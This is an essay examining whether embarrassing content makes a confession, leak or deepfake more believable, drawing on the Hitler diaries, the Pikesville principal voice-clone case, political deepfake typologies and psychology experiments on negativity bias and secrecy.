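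One remedy is to look for other evidence, as the 2024 amendment to Rule 804 does for statements by absent witnesses, but a confession can alter that evidence too. In one experiment, researchers accused a woman of stealing money from the office next door when she had in fact been sitting with the participants. When told that she denied it, 95 percent of participants stood by her alibi, but only 45 percent did when told that she had confessed. An analysis of Innocence Project cases found several kinds of faulty evidence in 78 percent of those with a false confession, and the confession had usually come first. A fingerprint match is good support for a confession if the examiner made it before hearing about the confession. It is weaker support if the examiner already knew, because the match may be partly a result of the confession.

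### The Hitler diaries

Whitmore and Crowe actually said the words that incriminated them. But a forger can also invent damaging words for someone else, and the apparent speaker's interests then don't affect what the forger writes.

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired Adolf Hitler's secret diaries. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged the volumes and sold them to the magazine through one of its reporters, Gerd Heidemann. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, inspected them in a Zurich bank and declared in *The Times* that they were authentic.

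The quantity of material impressed Trevor-Roper most. Heidemann had about sixty volumes, along with letters, notes and paintings that seemed to belong with them. Trevor-Roper asked himself why a forger would write sixty volumes when six would have been enough. *Stern* also wrongly assured him that tests had dated the paper to the right period and that it knew who had kept the diaries since the war. Handwriting experts had endorsed the writing, but some of the supposedly genuine samples they compared it with were also Kujau's work.

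The question about the sixty volumes is another form of "no one would fake this", based on the labour involved rather than the embarrassment. Trevor-Roper did not know the answer, which was that *Stern* was paying by the volume, so Kujau had good reason to keep writing.

Kujau mixed public events with undignified private details. In the diary, Hitler suffers from flatulence, records that Eva Braun says he has bad breath, and reminds himself to get her tickets for the Olympic Games. Hitler was dead, and these details did not embarrass Kujau. They were also easier to write than a convincing account of a military decision, which historians could have compared with other records. Yet they might seem authentic to a reader who expects a forger to make a dictator's diary grander.

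Trevor-Roper's stated reasons had more to do with the size and supposed history of the archive than with such entries. The entries may still have made the diaries more convincing to other readers. That would have mattered because the diaries portrayed Hitler favourably on graver subjects, showing him upset by the violence of Kristallnacht, the attack on Germany's Jews in November 1938. O'Connor's warning in *Williamson* fits this mixture well. Even if the remarks about digestion seemed candid, they would be no reason to believe the passages that made Hitler look better.

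Trevor-Roper had begun to express doubts in public by the time *Stern* held its press conference, two days after his article. In early May, the West German federal archives and government scientists established that the diaries were forged, without needing to decide whether Hitler would have written about his breath. The paper contained a whitening agent introduced only after the war, and the bindings contained modern synthetic fibres. Kujau had also copied much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes.

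### Looking bad on purpose

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, relied on a much milder version of the same reasoning when he predicted that creators would turn to raw and unflattering pictures. In a post from the end of 2025, quoted by PetaPixel, he wrote that flattering pictures had become "cheap to produce and boring to consume", and that rawness is different because "it's proof". According to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust what they see online*, he thinks the old feed of polished photographs is already dead, while people happily exchange blurry pictures and shaky videos in private messages.

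Mosseri expected "savvy creators" to lead the change, a word choice that implies calculation. Some creators earn their living from their followers' trust, so an unflattering picture can have commercial value. Followers notice that the picture is unflattering more readily than they notice this value, and they may not know how many worse pictures the creator deleted.

For a time, polish was probably a useful clue that a picture was synthetic. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,643 realistic-looking AI images posted on Instagram and Twitter between July 2022 and August 2023. More than 92 percent were clear and sharp, and many looked professionally staged and lit. Fewer than 9 percent had visible errors, such as extra fingers, so a viewer looking for mistakes would have missed most of the fakes.

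However, the researchers chose accounts that specialised in AI images, most of them openly. People showing off a new tool want impressive pictures, whereas someone passing off a fake as a snapshot would want it to look ordinary. The polish was partly a matter of taste, and forgers could drop it as soon as viewers learned to distrust it.

AI was already producing the imperfect look, as Mosseri had warned it would. *Instagram is betting on the momentum, not the reaction*, an article on his post, describes AI-generated influencers who copy the casual manner of people talking to their phones while getting ready to go out. Two makers of such characters have 2.2 million followers between them, and commenters often can't tell that the people are synthetic. This was observed in comments rather than tested, and some of the commenters may have been joking or automated themselves.

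Security footage hides errors even better. In July 2025, an AI-generated TikTok video made to look like home security footage showed rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night. It drew well over 100 million views, and many commenters said they had believed it. The comments don't show what share of viewers were fooled, and few people would be suspicious of a video about rabbits anyway. But the grainy picture made errors harder to notice, including a rabbit that vanishes partway through, and viewers expect poor quality from a cheap camera in the dark.

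## Who makes unflattering fakes of other people, and what do they gain?

A quarrel with someone is enough reason to invent something shameful about them, whether the quarrel is the faker's own or a client's. People who invent something shameful about themselves usually have an uncommon reason, such as protecting a friend or getting out of an interrogation room.

Researchers have begun to count how often political fakes are used to attack the person they show. A laboratory at Purdue University compiles the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). The paper mentions deepfakes used to accuse politicians of sexual scandals and others meant to influence voter turnout.

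Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, took a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. They sorted them by whether they looked realistic and whether they attacked or flattered their subject:

| | Attacks the subject | Flatters the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Darkfakes, 11.6% | Glowfakes, 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | Foefakes, 34.8% | Fanfakes, 43.5% |

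A darkfake might show a candidate admitting to an affair, and a glowfake might show the candidate giving a fine speech they never gave. Foefakes and fanfakes are obviously fictional. A foefake might turn an opponent into Darth Vader, and a fanfake might turn a favourite into a Marvel superhero.

Wack and colleagues emphasise how rare darkfakes were. But a viewer who wonders whether a realistic clip is genuine can leave out obviously unrealistic fakes, such as those with Darth Vader, and compare it only with realistic ones. The paper's percentages imply about eight darkfakes and seven glowfakes, so roughly 53 percent of the realistic fakes were attacks.

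That figure can replace one of the invented numbers in the likelihood ratio. If 10 percent of genuine clips are equally unflattering, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.53, or about 0.19, and a clip that started at even odds has a 16 percent chance of being genuine. If people mostly share scandals, so that 60 percent of the genuine clips in circulation are unflattering, the ratio is about 1.1 and the chance is 53 percent. The embarrassment isn't much of a reason to believe the clip in either case.

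Fifteen realistic fakes from one election are too few to estimate precisely what share of such fakes are attacks. The sample may also miss the most successful darkfakes, because nobody would report a fake that everyone believed. Still, embarrassment is strong evidence of authenticity only if attacks are a small minority of realistic fakes, and in this sample they were not a minority.

People who make these fakes don't always have a grudge of their own. The makers Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed in India for *Generative Propaganda* included influencers, political consultants and advertisers. Consultants and advertisers normally work for clients, so they may make a degrading clip just for the fee, with no feelings about its subject.

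### The Pikesville recording

On January 17, 2024, an audio clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to rant about "ungrateful black kids" and insult the area's Jewish residents. It sounded like a secret recording, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

Jmore's *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal* reports that at least three teachers received the clip by email, and that one of them told police she forwarded it to a student because she knew the student would spread it. The clip appeared on social media about half an hour after the email. An Instagram account about Baltimore crime, with 261,000 followers, was among those that posted it, and one version approached two million views within hours. According to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal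 racist audio stokes AI alarm*, the activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's dismissal in a post to his nearly one million followers on X, and later admitted he had been fooled.

The school system immediately removed Eiswert from his post, and strangers threatened him. When his union representative told a local reporter that the clip was probably AI, many of the reporter's readers thought this was an excuse.

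People had some reason to believe the recording. Before sharing it, Alfie Malone of Baltimore compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert and thought the voices matched. The speaker also named members of staff and used school jargon such as "grade-level expectations". But Malone told the BBC that people believed it mainly because it felt true. It reminded him of racism he had encountered at school and at work.

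Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, made the fake. Eiswert had talked to him about not renewing his contract because of poor performance, and police said Eiswert was also investigating him over an alleged theft of $1,916 from the school. They believed Darien wanted to discredit the principal before the principal could fire him.

According to Segelbaum and Griffin's *‘Life will never be the same’* (2025), Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the clip was fake and that he suspected Darien. Police then linked Darien to the Gmail account that had sent it. A forensic specialist found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had added background noise afterwards to make the clip more realistic. In April 2024 police charged Darien and announced that the clip was fake.

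Police needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, which held the most damning evidence. He had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. One of his files was named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3". In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

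The ugliness of the remarks was useful to Darien, because Eiswert would not have lost his post as school principal over a clip of him grumbling about paperwork. A listener, however, might have thought that nobody would invent such ugly remarks for a principal.

The inside knowledge misled people much as accurate details do in false confessions. The staff names were evidence that someone close to the school was involved, but that person was the forger. The added noise also made the fake more convincing, since people expect a hidden microphone to pick up more than a voice.

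If police were right about Darien's plan, people had to believe the clip only until the school got rid of Eiswert. Darien's lawyer, who had an obvious reason to say so, told the court that he could not have foreseen criminal charges. If that is true, the risk of jail did nothing to deter him.

Exposing the clip as fake did not completely repair the damage. Months later, a woman who lived opposite the school talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though it were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she agreed, but said she was still angry about it. A friend of Malone's had never heard that it was fake.

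Political forgers have used the same format. Shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary elections in September 2023, audio clips spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a project that tracks election deepfakes, calls this one of the first widely covered cases of its kind. The leader's opponents stood to gain from the clips, whoever made them, and he had only days to respond.

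### Politicians who post fakes themselves

Darien hid behind an anonymous email address, but some politicians openly attack their opponents with fakes. During the 2025 race for mayor of New York, former governor Andrew Cuomo's team put out a realistic deepfake meant to smear his opponent Zohran Mamdani, which Wack and colleagues classify as a darkfake. It also put out one that showed Cuomo doing various jobs around the city, which they classify as a glowfake. With the same tools available for both, the campaign made its own candidate look good and his rival look bad.

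In the same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a foefake to criticise Donald Trump's ballroom renovation during a government shutdown. The White House shared fanfakes of Trump as Superman and as a Jedi.

A politician who posts an obviously unreal video of an opponent doesn't expect viewers to mistake it for a recording. Wack and colleagues think such fakes work through humour, emotion and familiar cultural references. Their example is a set of flattering images from 2024 that linked Trump with P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that animal control officers had put down. Voters could warm to Trump without believing the images were real. A foefake may work the same way in reverse, by linking an opponent with something ridiculous or sinister.

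### Why make a fake that viewers doubt?

Doubt is a bigger problem for a forger who wants to pass a fake off as real. Still, several experiments suggest that a clip can do harm even when viewers suspect it is fake, although each experiment has weaknesses.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people fake confessions and told some of them beforehand that the video was a deepfake. In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, an invented local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe in what looks like secret footage from a bar. In the script, published in the supplement to their *Seeing is Believing*, he says that not even his wife knows. He stops talking when somebody walks past with a beer.

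Participants then said whether Carter was guilty, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"). Zero meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

In the first experiment, people who received the warning gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The average was also 0.87 among the 52 who said they thought the video was a deepfake, so the difference wasn't due only to people who may not have believed the warning. Just over half of those 52 explained that they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video. The warned group also considered him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

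In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without any warning gave an average rating of 2.14, against 0.62 for those told that this video was fake and −0.29 for the control group. So the warning removed most of the effect, but not all. A vaguer warning that deepfakes exist lowered the rating to 0.73, even though it did not make people more likely to think they were watching one.

The third experiment used a very different confession, in which an invented vegan influencer apologises to her followers because someone saw her eating a burger. Among 223 British participants, 87.5 percent of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged from the video that she had eaten the burger, compared with 56 percent of those who were warned. Of the 30 people who were warned and thought the video was fake, half still relied on what it showed.

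Clark and Lewandowsky point out a problem with how they framed the task. Carter did not exist, so participants were judging an invented man in an invented deepfake. Some may have called him guilty in the way people call a character in a crime film guilty, while knowing that the actor did nothing. Their written explanations gave no sign of this, but Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule it out. This is a serious problem because participants who were playing along with the story would give the same answers as participants who could not disregard a fake.

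A larger follow-up with 1,250 British participants had a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, made a deepfake in which a woman says she saw a local politician flee a car crash he had caused. The fake harms the politician, who never appears in it. A warning greatly reduced the video's effect on how guilty people thought he was, but the warned group still rated him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did.

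Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Half the score was based on what participants wrote about the case in their own words. Someone who mentioned the accusation but called it unconfirmed scored higher than someone who didn't mention the politician, and people who hadn't seen the video had no accusation to mention. The politician was also fictional, so participants may still have been playing along.

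### Fakes of real politicians

Experiments with real politicians avoid this problem, because participants already know something about them and may already like or dislike them. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran one in the United States and the Netherlands and published it in *Communication Research* as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026).

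*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which more than 3,000 adults watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. The researchers questioned participants again two and five days later.

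In both countries, participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinion of the politician fell. It fell most among the politician's existing supporters, while those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma could hardly think worse of them. Participants did not adopt the views in the clips. Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake, for instance, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

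A fact-check shown right after the video made people believe it even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week anyway. Seeing the clip twice harmed Pelosi more than seeing it once, though it did not make the clip more believable.

These results show that a clip can do harm even if most viewers doubt it. They are weaker evidence that the doubters themselves think less of the subject, because a minority who were fooled could account for the fall in the average. If a fifth of the audience believed that Pelosi had praised the rioters and thought much less of her, the average opinion of her would fall even though most viewers remained sceptical. A forger might be content whether the clip swayed the doubters or only fooled a minority.

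Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) looked more closely at the link between belief and harm in *Beyond Credibility*. They showed 802 Austrians one of four short videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first was genuine footage from an interview about Christian values in Europe. The second added a caption to the same footage, falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third spliced in audio from other interviews to support the claim. In the fourth, a deepfake, a voice imitator said outright that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

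Viewers rated the deepfake 2.37 for credibility on a scale from 1 to 7, the lowest of the four, and the genuine video 3.78. Even so, those who saw the deepfake were more inclined to think that von der Leyen wanted to favour Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47), and they rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The spliced video gave at least as strong an impression of favouritism as the deepfake but had no clear effect on her integrity rating.

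Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether differences in credibility explained the false impressions and found no sign that they did. This suggests that people can pick up a claim from a video they don't trust. However, they measured the false impression of von der Leyen with a single question, asked everything in one sitting, and used a claim that sounded fairly plausible for a Christian Democrat. The effects were small. An average of 4.01 is the middle of the scale, so the typical viewer was unsure about her views, not convinced by the fake.

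Weikmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by V. Dan, in which crude edits as well as deepfakes damaged a fictitious politician. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage, unlike those in the Pelosi and Buma study.

### "Too crude to fool anyone"

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands that tested plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. The implausible ones were less credible to participants but did more damage to the politician's standing. This is evidence against the idea that a sensible forger would choose something tamer, which assumes that forgers do best when viewers believe them.

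A forger who wants to hurt a rival therefore has a reason to choose the outrageous line over the believable one. The harm may last only a few days, but that can be enough just before a vote, or when an employer reacts within hours, as Eiswert's did. And if a clip costs no more than a website subscription, it can be worth making even if most of the audience laughs at it.

Crude content can still be evidence that a clip is fake, since real politicians seldom say such things even in private. But it can't support the claim that nobody would have made the clip up.

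## Do people find unflattering statements more believable?

Alfie Malone believed the Pikesville recording because it fitted his experience, not because he had reasoned that nobody would fake it. Others who accept a damaging clip may never think about a forger's motives either.

Psychologists have studied three reasons why someone might trust an unflattering statement, mostly using written statements and speeches. The statement may seem to cost its source something, it may simply be bad news, or it may seem to come from somewhere private. Only trust in a source who bears a cost is the inference from embarrassment, but the three often occur together. A hospital with an infection problem shows how they can come apart:

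| What people hear | Costly to the source? | Bad news? | Seems hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's director announces that 10 percent of patients catch an infection there | Yes | Yes | No |
| A statistics office publishes the same figure | No | Yes | No |
| A researcher leaks a memo showing that infections are rare | No | No | Yes |
| A rival hospital leaks a memo showing that infections are common | No | Yes | Yes |

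The rival's memo may feel as convincing as the director's announcement, although the rival gives up nothing by releasing it. The same applies to a leaked clip of a political opponent.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams asked people to read an interview in which either a criminal or a respected official argued that the courts should be either tougher or more lenient. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for tougher courts. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the experiment to show that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

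Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined this reasoning more closely in 1978. Students read a speech in which a politician accused a company of polluting a river. The researchers varied the politician's described background (ties to business or to environmentalists) and audience (the company's supporters or its critics). Students found him more sincere and more persuasive when his background or audience would have led them to expect the opposite speech.

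The usual explanation is that listeners consider why a speaker took a position, and are more likely to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. A psychology textbook published by Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case. Listeners discount testimony that supports the paying side because the money is enough to explain it. If the testimony damages that side's case, the money can't be the reason for it, and listeners are more likely to conclude that the witness believes what they are saying.

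This is close to the reasoning behind the rule on statements against interest, and it suggests that people use that reasoning without legal training. But the river experiment didn't separate risk to the speaker from surprise. A politician who attacks a company in front of its supporters risks losing their votes. A politician with a business background who attacks the same company in front of environmentalists may lose nothing. His speech would still be unexpected, and students might trust him only because they assume he has heard the company's side.

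Neither experiment involved much embarrassment. The criminal who wanted tougher courts argued against his interests, but he didn't confess to anything or make himself look foolish. His readers also had no reason to doubt that he had given the interview. They were judging whether to agree with him, whereas someone who hears a leaked recording must first decide whether the speaker said the words.

### Bad news

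People may also believe an unflattering statement because they find bad news more credible than good news, whoever reports it. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig tested this in *Sad, thus true* (2009) by describing the same fact in two ways. In one of his three experiments, half the participants read that 80 percent of German marriages last ten years or longer, and the other half read that 20 percent end in divorce within ten years. Those who read the divorce version gave it higher ratings for truth.

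Hilbig called this a negativity bias in judgments of truth. The difference between the two versions was 0.60 to 0.82 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium to large. Pacific Standard's *Sad But True* speculated that the same tendency could make attack advertising even more common. That goes far beyond the evidence, because a divorce rate isn't an accusation against anyone. It embarrasses nobody in particular, and the statistician who reports it loses nothing by doing so, so participants could not have been making the inference from embarrassment.

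Koch, Peter and Obermaier (2013) also found this bias in *Optimisten glaubt man nicht* ("Nobody believes optimists"). They showed 204 students in southern Germany statements about health in Hamburg, one of which was either that 45 percent of residents over 65 had chronic health problems or that 55 percent did not. The students rated the negative versions 3.36 for credibility on a five-point scale and the positive versions 2.84. The wording accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the ratings.

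The researchers then put eight such statistics into an invented interview with a politician, Andreas Neubauer, and showed it to 980 people. Readers rated the statistics' credibility at 3.51 when he stated them all negatively and 3.10 when he stated them all positively. They also considered him somewhat more trustworthy when he was negative (3.65 against 3.33), though no more competent. But the wording now accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in credibility ratings. A bias that is strong when people read isolated sentences may matter much less when they read a whole article.

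In this experiment, readers of the cheerful interview were also slightly more likely to think Neubauer was trying to win them over, and people who felt pushed trusted him and his figures less. Perhaps people doubt good news because they so often hear it from advertisers and politicians. But in the researchers' statistical model, suspicion of Neubauer's motives explained only a small part of the effect. He also had no obvious reason to hide the bad figures, so readers may have been reacting to a sales pitch, but they weren't giving him credit for admitting something against his own interest.

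Another theory is that people associate bad news with journalism, which they tend to trust. Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues tested this in *Trusting the Facts* (2022), where 2,726 Swedes gave 39,811 ratings of 15 true statistics about climate change, vaccines and immigration. For example, participants read either that 25 percent of animal and plant species were threatened with extinction or that 75 percent were not. The negative versions scored 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a little over a third of a standard deviation and roughly half the effect Hilbig found.

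If people use negativity as a sign that a statement comes from the news, they should need that sign less once they know the source. But when the researchers told participants that the news media had presented the statistics, the gap shrank only from 0.11 to 0.10. Learning the source raised the ratings more among people who trusted the media, but it did not shrink the gap more for them. The theory could still be partly right, since the researchers never compared the media with a source that people associate with good news, such as a politician.

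People's existing opinions on the issue mattered far more. The gap between negative and positive versions differed by 0.30 between people whose opinions completely fitted the negative wording and those whose opinions completely fitted the positive wording. That difference is three times the average gap. A Swede who distrusts vaccines may readily believe a figure about how often they fail because it confirms an opinion, not because bad news is convincing in itself.

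### When bad news loses its advantage

For *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, the psychologists Mariela Jaffé and Rainer Greifeneder wrote eight new statements about women in German-speaking countries, on subjects such as health and driving. They expected people to believe negative statements more often than positive ones, but found the opposite. Their 182 students judged 56 percent of the positive statements true and 50 percent of the negative ones, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

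They noticed that the few negative statements people tended to believe were less bad than expected. For instance, only 7 percent of the women rated their own health as bad or very bad. So they asked another 81 people to guess the figures, then changed the statements so that the bad figures were lower than people had guessed. A new group of 114 participants judged 55 percent of the altered negative statements true and 43 percent of the positive ones. The bias had returned, and at 0.61 standard deviations it was about as large as the smallest effect Hilbig had reported.

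Another experiment, with 234 people, compared figures conveying bad news that were lower than participants expected with those that were higher. Participants believed 57 percent of the lower figures and 45 percent of the higher ones. For good news, belief did not depend on whether the figure was above or below what they expected.

Jaffé and Greifeneder's participants were less willing to believe bad news when it was worse than they expected. The researchers suggest that people like to believe the world is better than they feared, but they did not test that explanation directly. The finding fits poorly with the view that negativity bias explains why people believe shocking claims. It also fits poorly with the argument that "no one would make this up", which is supposed to become more convincing as the content gets worse. However, a statistic about health is very different from a scandal, so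 the finding may not carry over.

The bias may also depend on whom the news is about. In *Negative Is True Here and Now*, Jaffé and Greifeneder first asked 58 Germans to judge statements about Germany and about distant countries such as Peru and Ghana. The participants believed 56 percent of the negative statements and 44 percent of the positive ones. They believed statements about Germany more often than statements about distant countries (54 against 46 percent), but distance made no clear difference to the bias. In a follow-up with 81 people, the bias appeared for Germany but seemed to reverse for distant countries. The researchers regarded this result as weak evidence because they had chosen the follow-up statements based on how people had responded to them before.

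They then ran a stricter test, which a journal accepted before they collected any data. They wrote 56 new statements that were about equally accurate for Germany and Ireland, and told 134 people living in Germany that the statements were about one country or the other. They found no bias overall. Participants who read about Germany believed 65 percent of the negative statements and 62 percent of the positive ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Those who read about Ireland believed 58 percent of the negative statements and 62 percent of the positive ones.

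Grammar may also explain part of the effect. Many negative statements contain a word such as "not", and *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* reports five studies that tried to separate the effect of such words from the effect of bad content. Negation had the more stable influence. One possible reason is that "the mayor was not in Paris" is true if she was anywhere else in the world, whereas "the mayor was in Paris" is true only if she was there. A recording of a mayor using a slur is shameful but contains no negation, so this part of the bias would not make it more believable.

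The Swedish experiment is good evidence of a modest bias for at least some statistics. The smaller experiments show that the bias can disappear or reverse with different statements, so it is not a general rule.

### What seems hidden

A leaked document can also gain credibility because it was kept secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on how Americans use secret information in foreign policy. The heuristic in the title is the rule of thumb that secret information is better information. An article reposted on a political forum as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) gives the details of two of the experiments.

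In one study, 97 people recruited online imagined advising the State Department on whether to support four foreign politicians. They read one good thing and one bad thing about each. A politician might have handled a border dispute well, for example, but seemed to be a crook. Some participants learned that the bad information was classified and the good information public, and others learned the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was secret.

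The secret facts that hurt the politicians were scandalous, so this result could reflect the inference from embarrassment, but another experiment makes that less likely. Researchers gave 56 students two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers' explanation that the papers argued for different sides and that chance determined which one they described as previously classified. Students rated the Council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Neither paper was scandalous, so secrecy seems to raise a document's perceived quality even when its contents aren't embarrassing.

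In the remaining experiment, people also thought better of others' decisions when they were based on secret information. The three experiments were published together, and the two with known sample sizes were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The rule of thumb has some merit. Governments often classify information because it was hard to get, and Travers told the article's author that relying on secrecy sometimes works. But the researchers warned in The New York Times that people inflate the value of such information "simply because it is secret". If the same happens with leaks, voters may give too much weight to a stolen memo whose contents they could have read in a press release. They might do so whether the leak flatters a politician or disgraces them.

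Participants in the experiments rated how good the information was, and nobody prompted them to suspect a forgery, so the results do not show that secrecy makes people more likely to think a document is genuine. A viewer who has already accepted a leaked clip as real may overrate its importance, which is a different mistake from accepting a fake.

A better reason to value private speech is that people who don't know anyone is listening have less reason to perform, so what they say may be closer to what they think. A psychology textbook from Macmillan notes that advertisers exploit this by staging private conversations about dish detergent. Companies also pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, and some of these writers add typos on purpose to seem like ordinary people. The background noise in the Pikesville recording similarly made it seem like a real private conversation. A forger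 can easily add such signs of privacy.

### Which effect is at work in a leak?

When a rival leaks a secret recording of a candidate's insult, viewers might believe it because it is unflattering, because it was recorded secretly, or both. They might also reason that the candidate would not have said something so damaging without meaning it. The people who trusted the criminal reasoned similarly, but the candidate did not release the clip.

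Researchers could separate these effects by showing everyone the same embarrassing, secretly made recording and varying only who released it. They would tell some viewers that the candidate's own party released it and others that the rival did. If viewers were using the inference from embarrassment properly, the first group would find the recording more believable. None of the experiments on speakers, statistics or secret papers made that comparison.

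## Does a scandalous political video look more real or less real to viewers?

The experiments on statistics and secret papers measured how much people believed what they read, and participants had no reason to suspect a forgery. Other researchers have shown people real and fake political videos and asked which were real. If viewers reason that no one would make up something so damaging, a scandalous clip should look more real than a dull one.

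### Fake scandals about Elizabeth Warren

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two experiments run in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had been a candidate.

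The researchers filmed a professional Warren impersonator in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos, then used the footage to make deepfakes. In an explanation quoted by Nieman Lab, which covered an earlier draft of the paper, they said they studied what Democratic politicians had said in past scandals when they didn't know a microphone was on, then wrote lines in Warren's style that would sound plausible in a similar scandal.

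A deepfake video of a scandal involving Warren convinced 42 percent of the participants who saw it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The same scandal convinced 44 percent of those who heard it as audio and 42 percent of those who read it as a headline, so the video was no more persuasive than the text. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes a similar result from Ireland. An undergraduate's deepfakes made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians they targeted, but the effect was not consistently larger than that of the same claims in plain text.

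Another group in the Warren experiment watched a comedy sketch in which she was clearly played by an impersonator. In the earlier draft, 30 percent of this group still thought the scandal was probably real, though the other figures in that draft were one to five points higher than in the later version. Much of the belief in the deepfake may therefore have had little to do with how convincing it looked.

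This experiment can't show whether scandal makes a fake more believable, because every version was scandalous and the researchers deliberately kept the lines plausible. They left it to others to find out how outrageous a fake can be before people stop believing it.

### Mild fakes and shocking ones

The second experiment comes closer to answering that question. The same people watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the deepfakes, which differed in quality, setting and subject. Only 21 percent identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan during a debate, while 89 percent identified one in which Donald Trump announces before the election that he is resigning. Lucas concluded that a deepfake becomes less credible as its content becomes more controversial, "diminishing its potential to cause political scandal".

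Most viewers were more inclined to believe the dull remark about tax than the resignation, contrary to the inference from embarrassment. A viewer who used that inference would have thought that a forger had little reason to invent the tax remark, but would have been more inclined to believe the resignation because nobody would dare to invent it.

However, the clips also differed in how easily viewers could check them against the news. Trump's resignation would have led every news broadcast in the country, so a viewer could reject the clip by remembering that he was still president. A candidate's insult at a private dinner might have gone unreported, so viewers could not reject that clip just because they hadn't heard about it. A resignation is also not necessarily a disgrace, since politicians can resign honourably.

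Viewers may have recognized some of the fakes for other reasons. Nieman Lab noticed that the captions on a fake CNN clip and a fake Fox News clip had the wrong spacing or typeface. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024), which reused 12 of the clips, describes some of the speeches as satirical. Viewers who spotted a joke or a badly made caption didn't need to judge whether the content was believable.

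### Genuine clips that viewers rejected

Some of the eight clips were genuine, and here a viewer's party made a large difference:

| Genuine clip | Democrats who thought it was real | Republicans who thought it was real |
|---|---|---|
| A live microphone catches Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election | 20% | 50% |
| Trump gets the name of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrong | 87% | 51% |
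| Trump urges Americans to be careful about COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |

(The figures for the Tim Cook clip come from the earlier draft.)

Viewers who supported the politician's party were much less likely than opponents to accept an embarrassing clip as real. The gap was 30 percentage points for Obama and 36 for Trump. It reversed for the COVID-19 clip, which made Trump look responsible, at least to people who were cautious about the virus. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to believe that clip, though they were not generally suspicious of videos of Trump.

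The Obama clip is especially hard to reconcile with the inference. It was damaging and Obama didn't know he was being recorded, the two features that are supposed to make a leak convincing. Obama never claimed it was fake, yet only half of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats believed it. A few years later, in one of the experiments by Groh and colleagues, 302 people watched a selection of videos from a set of 60. The Obama clip was the genuine video they were least likely to recognise as real, according to the January 2024 preprint of the paper.

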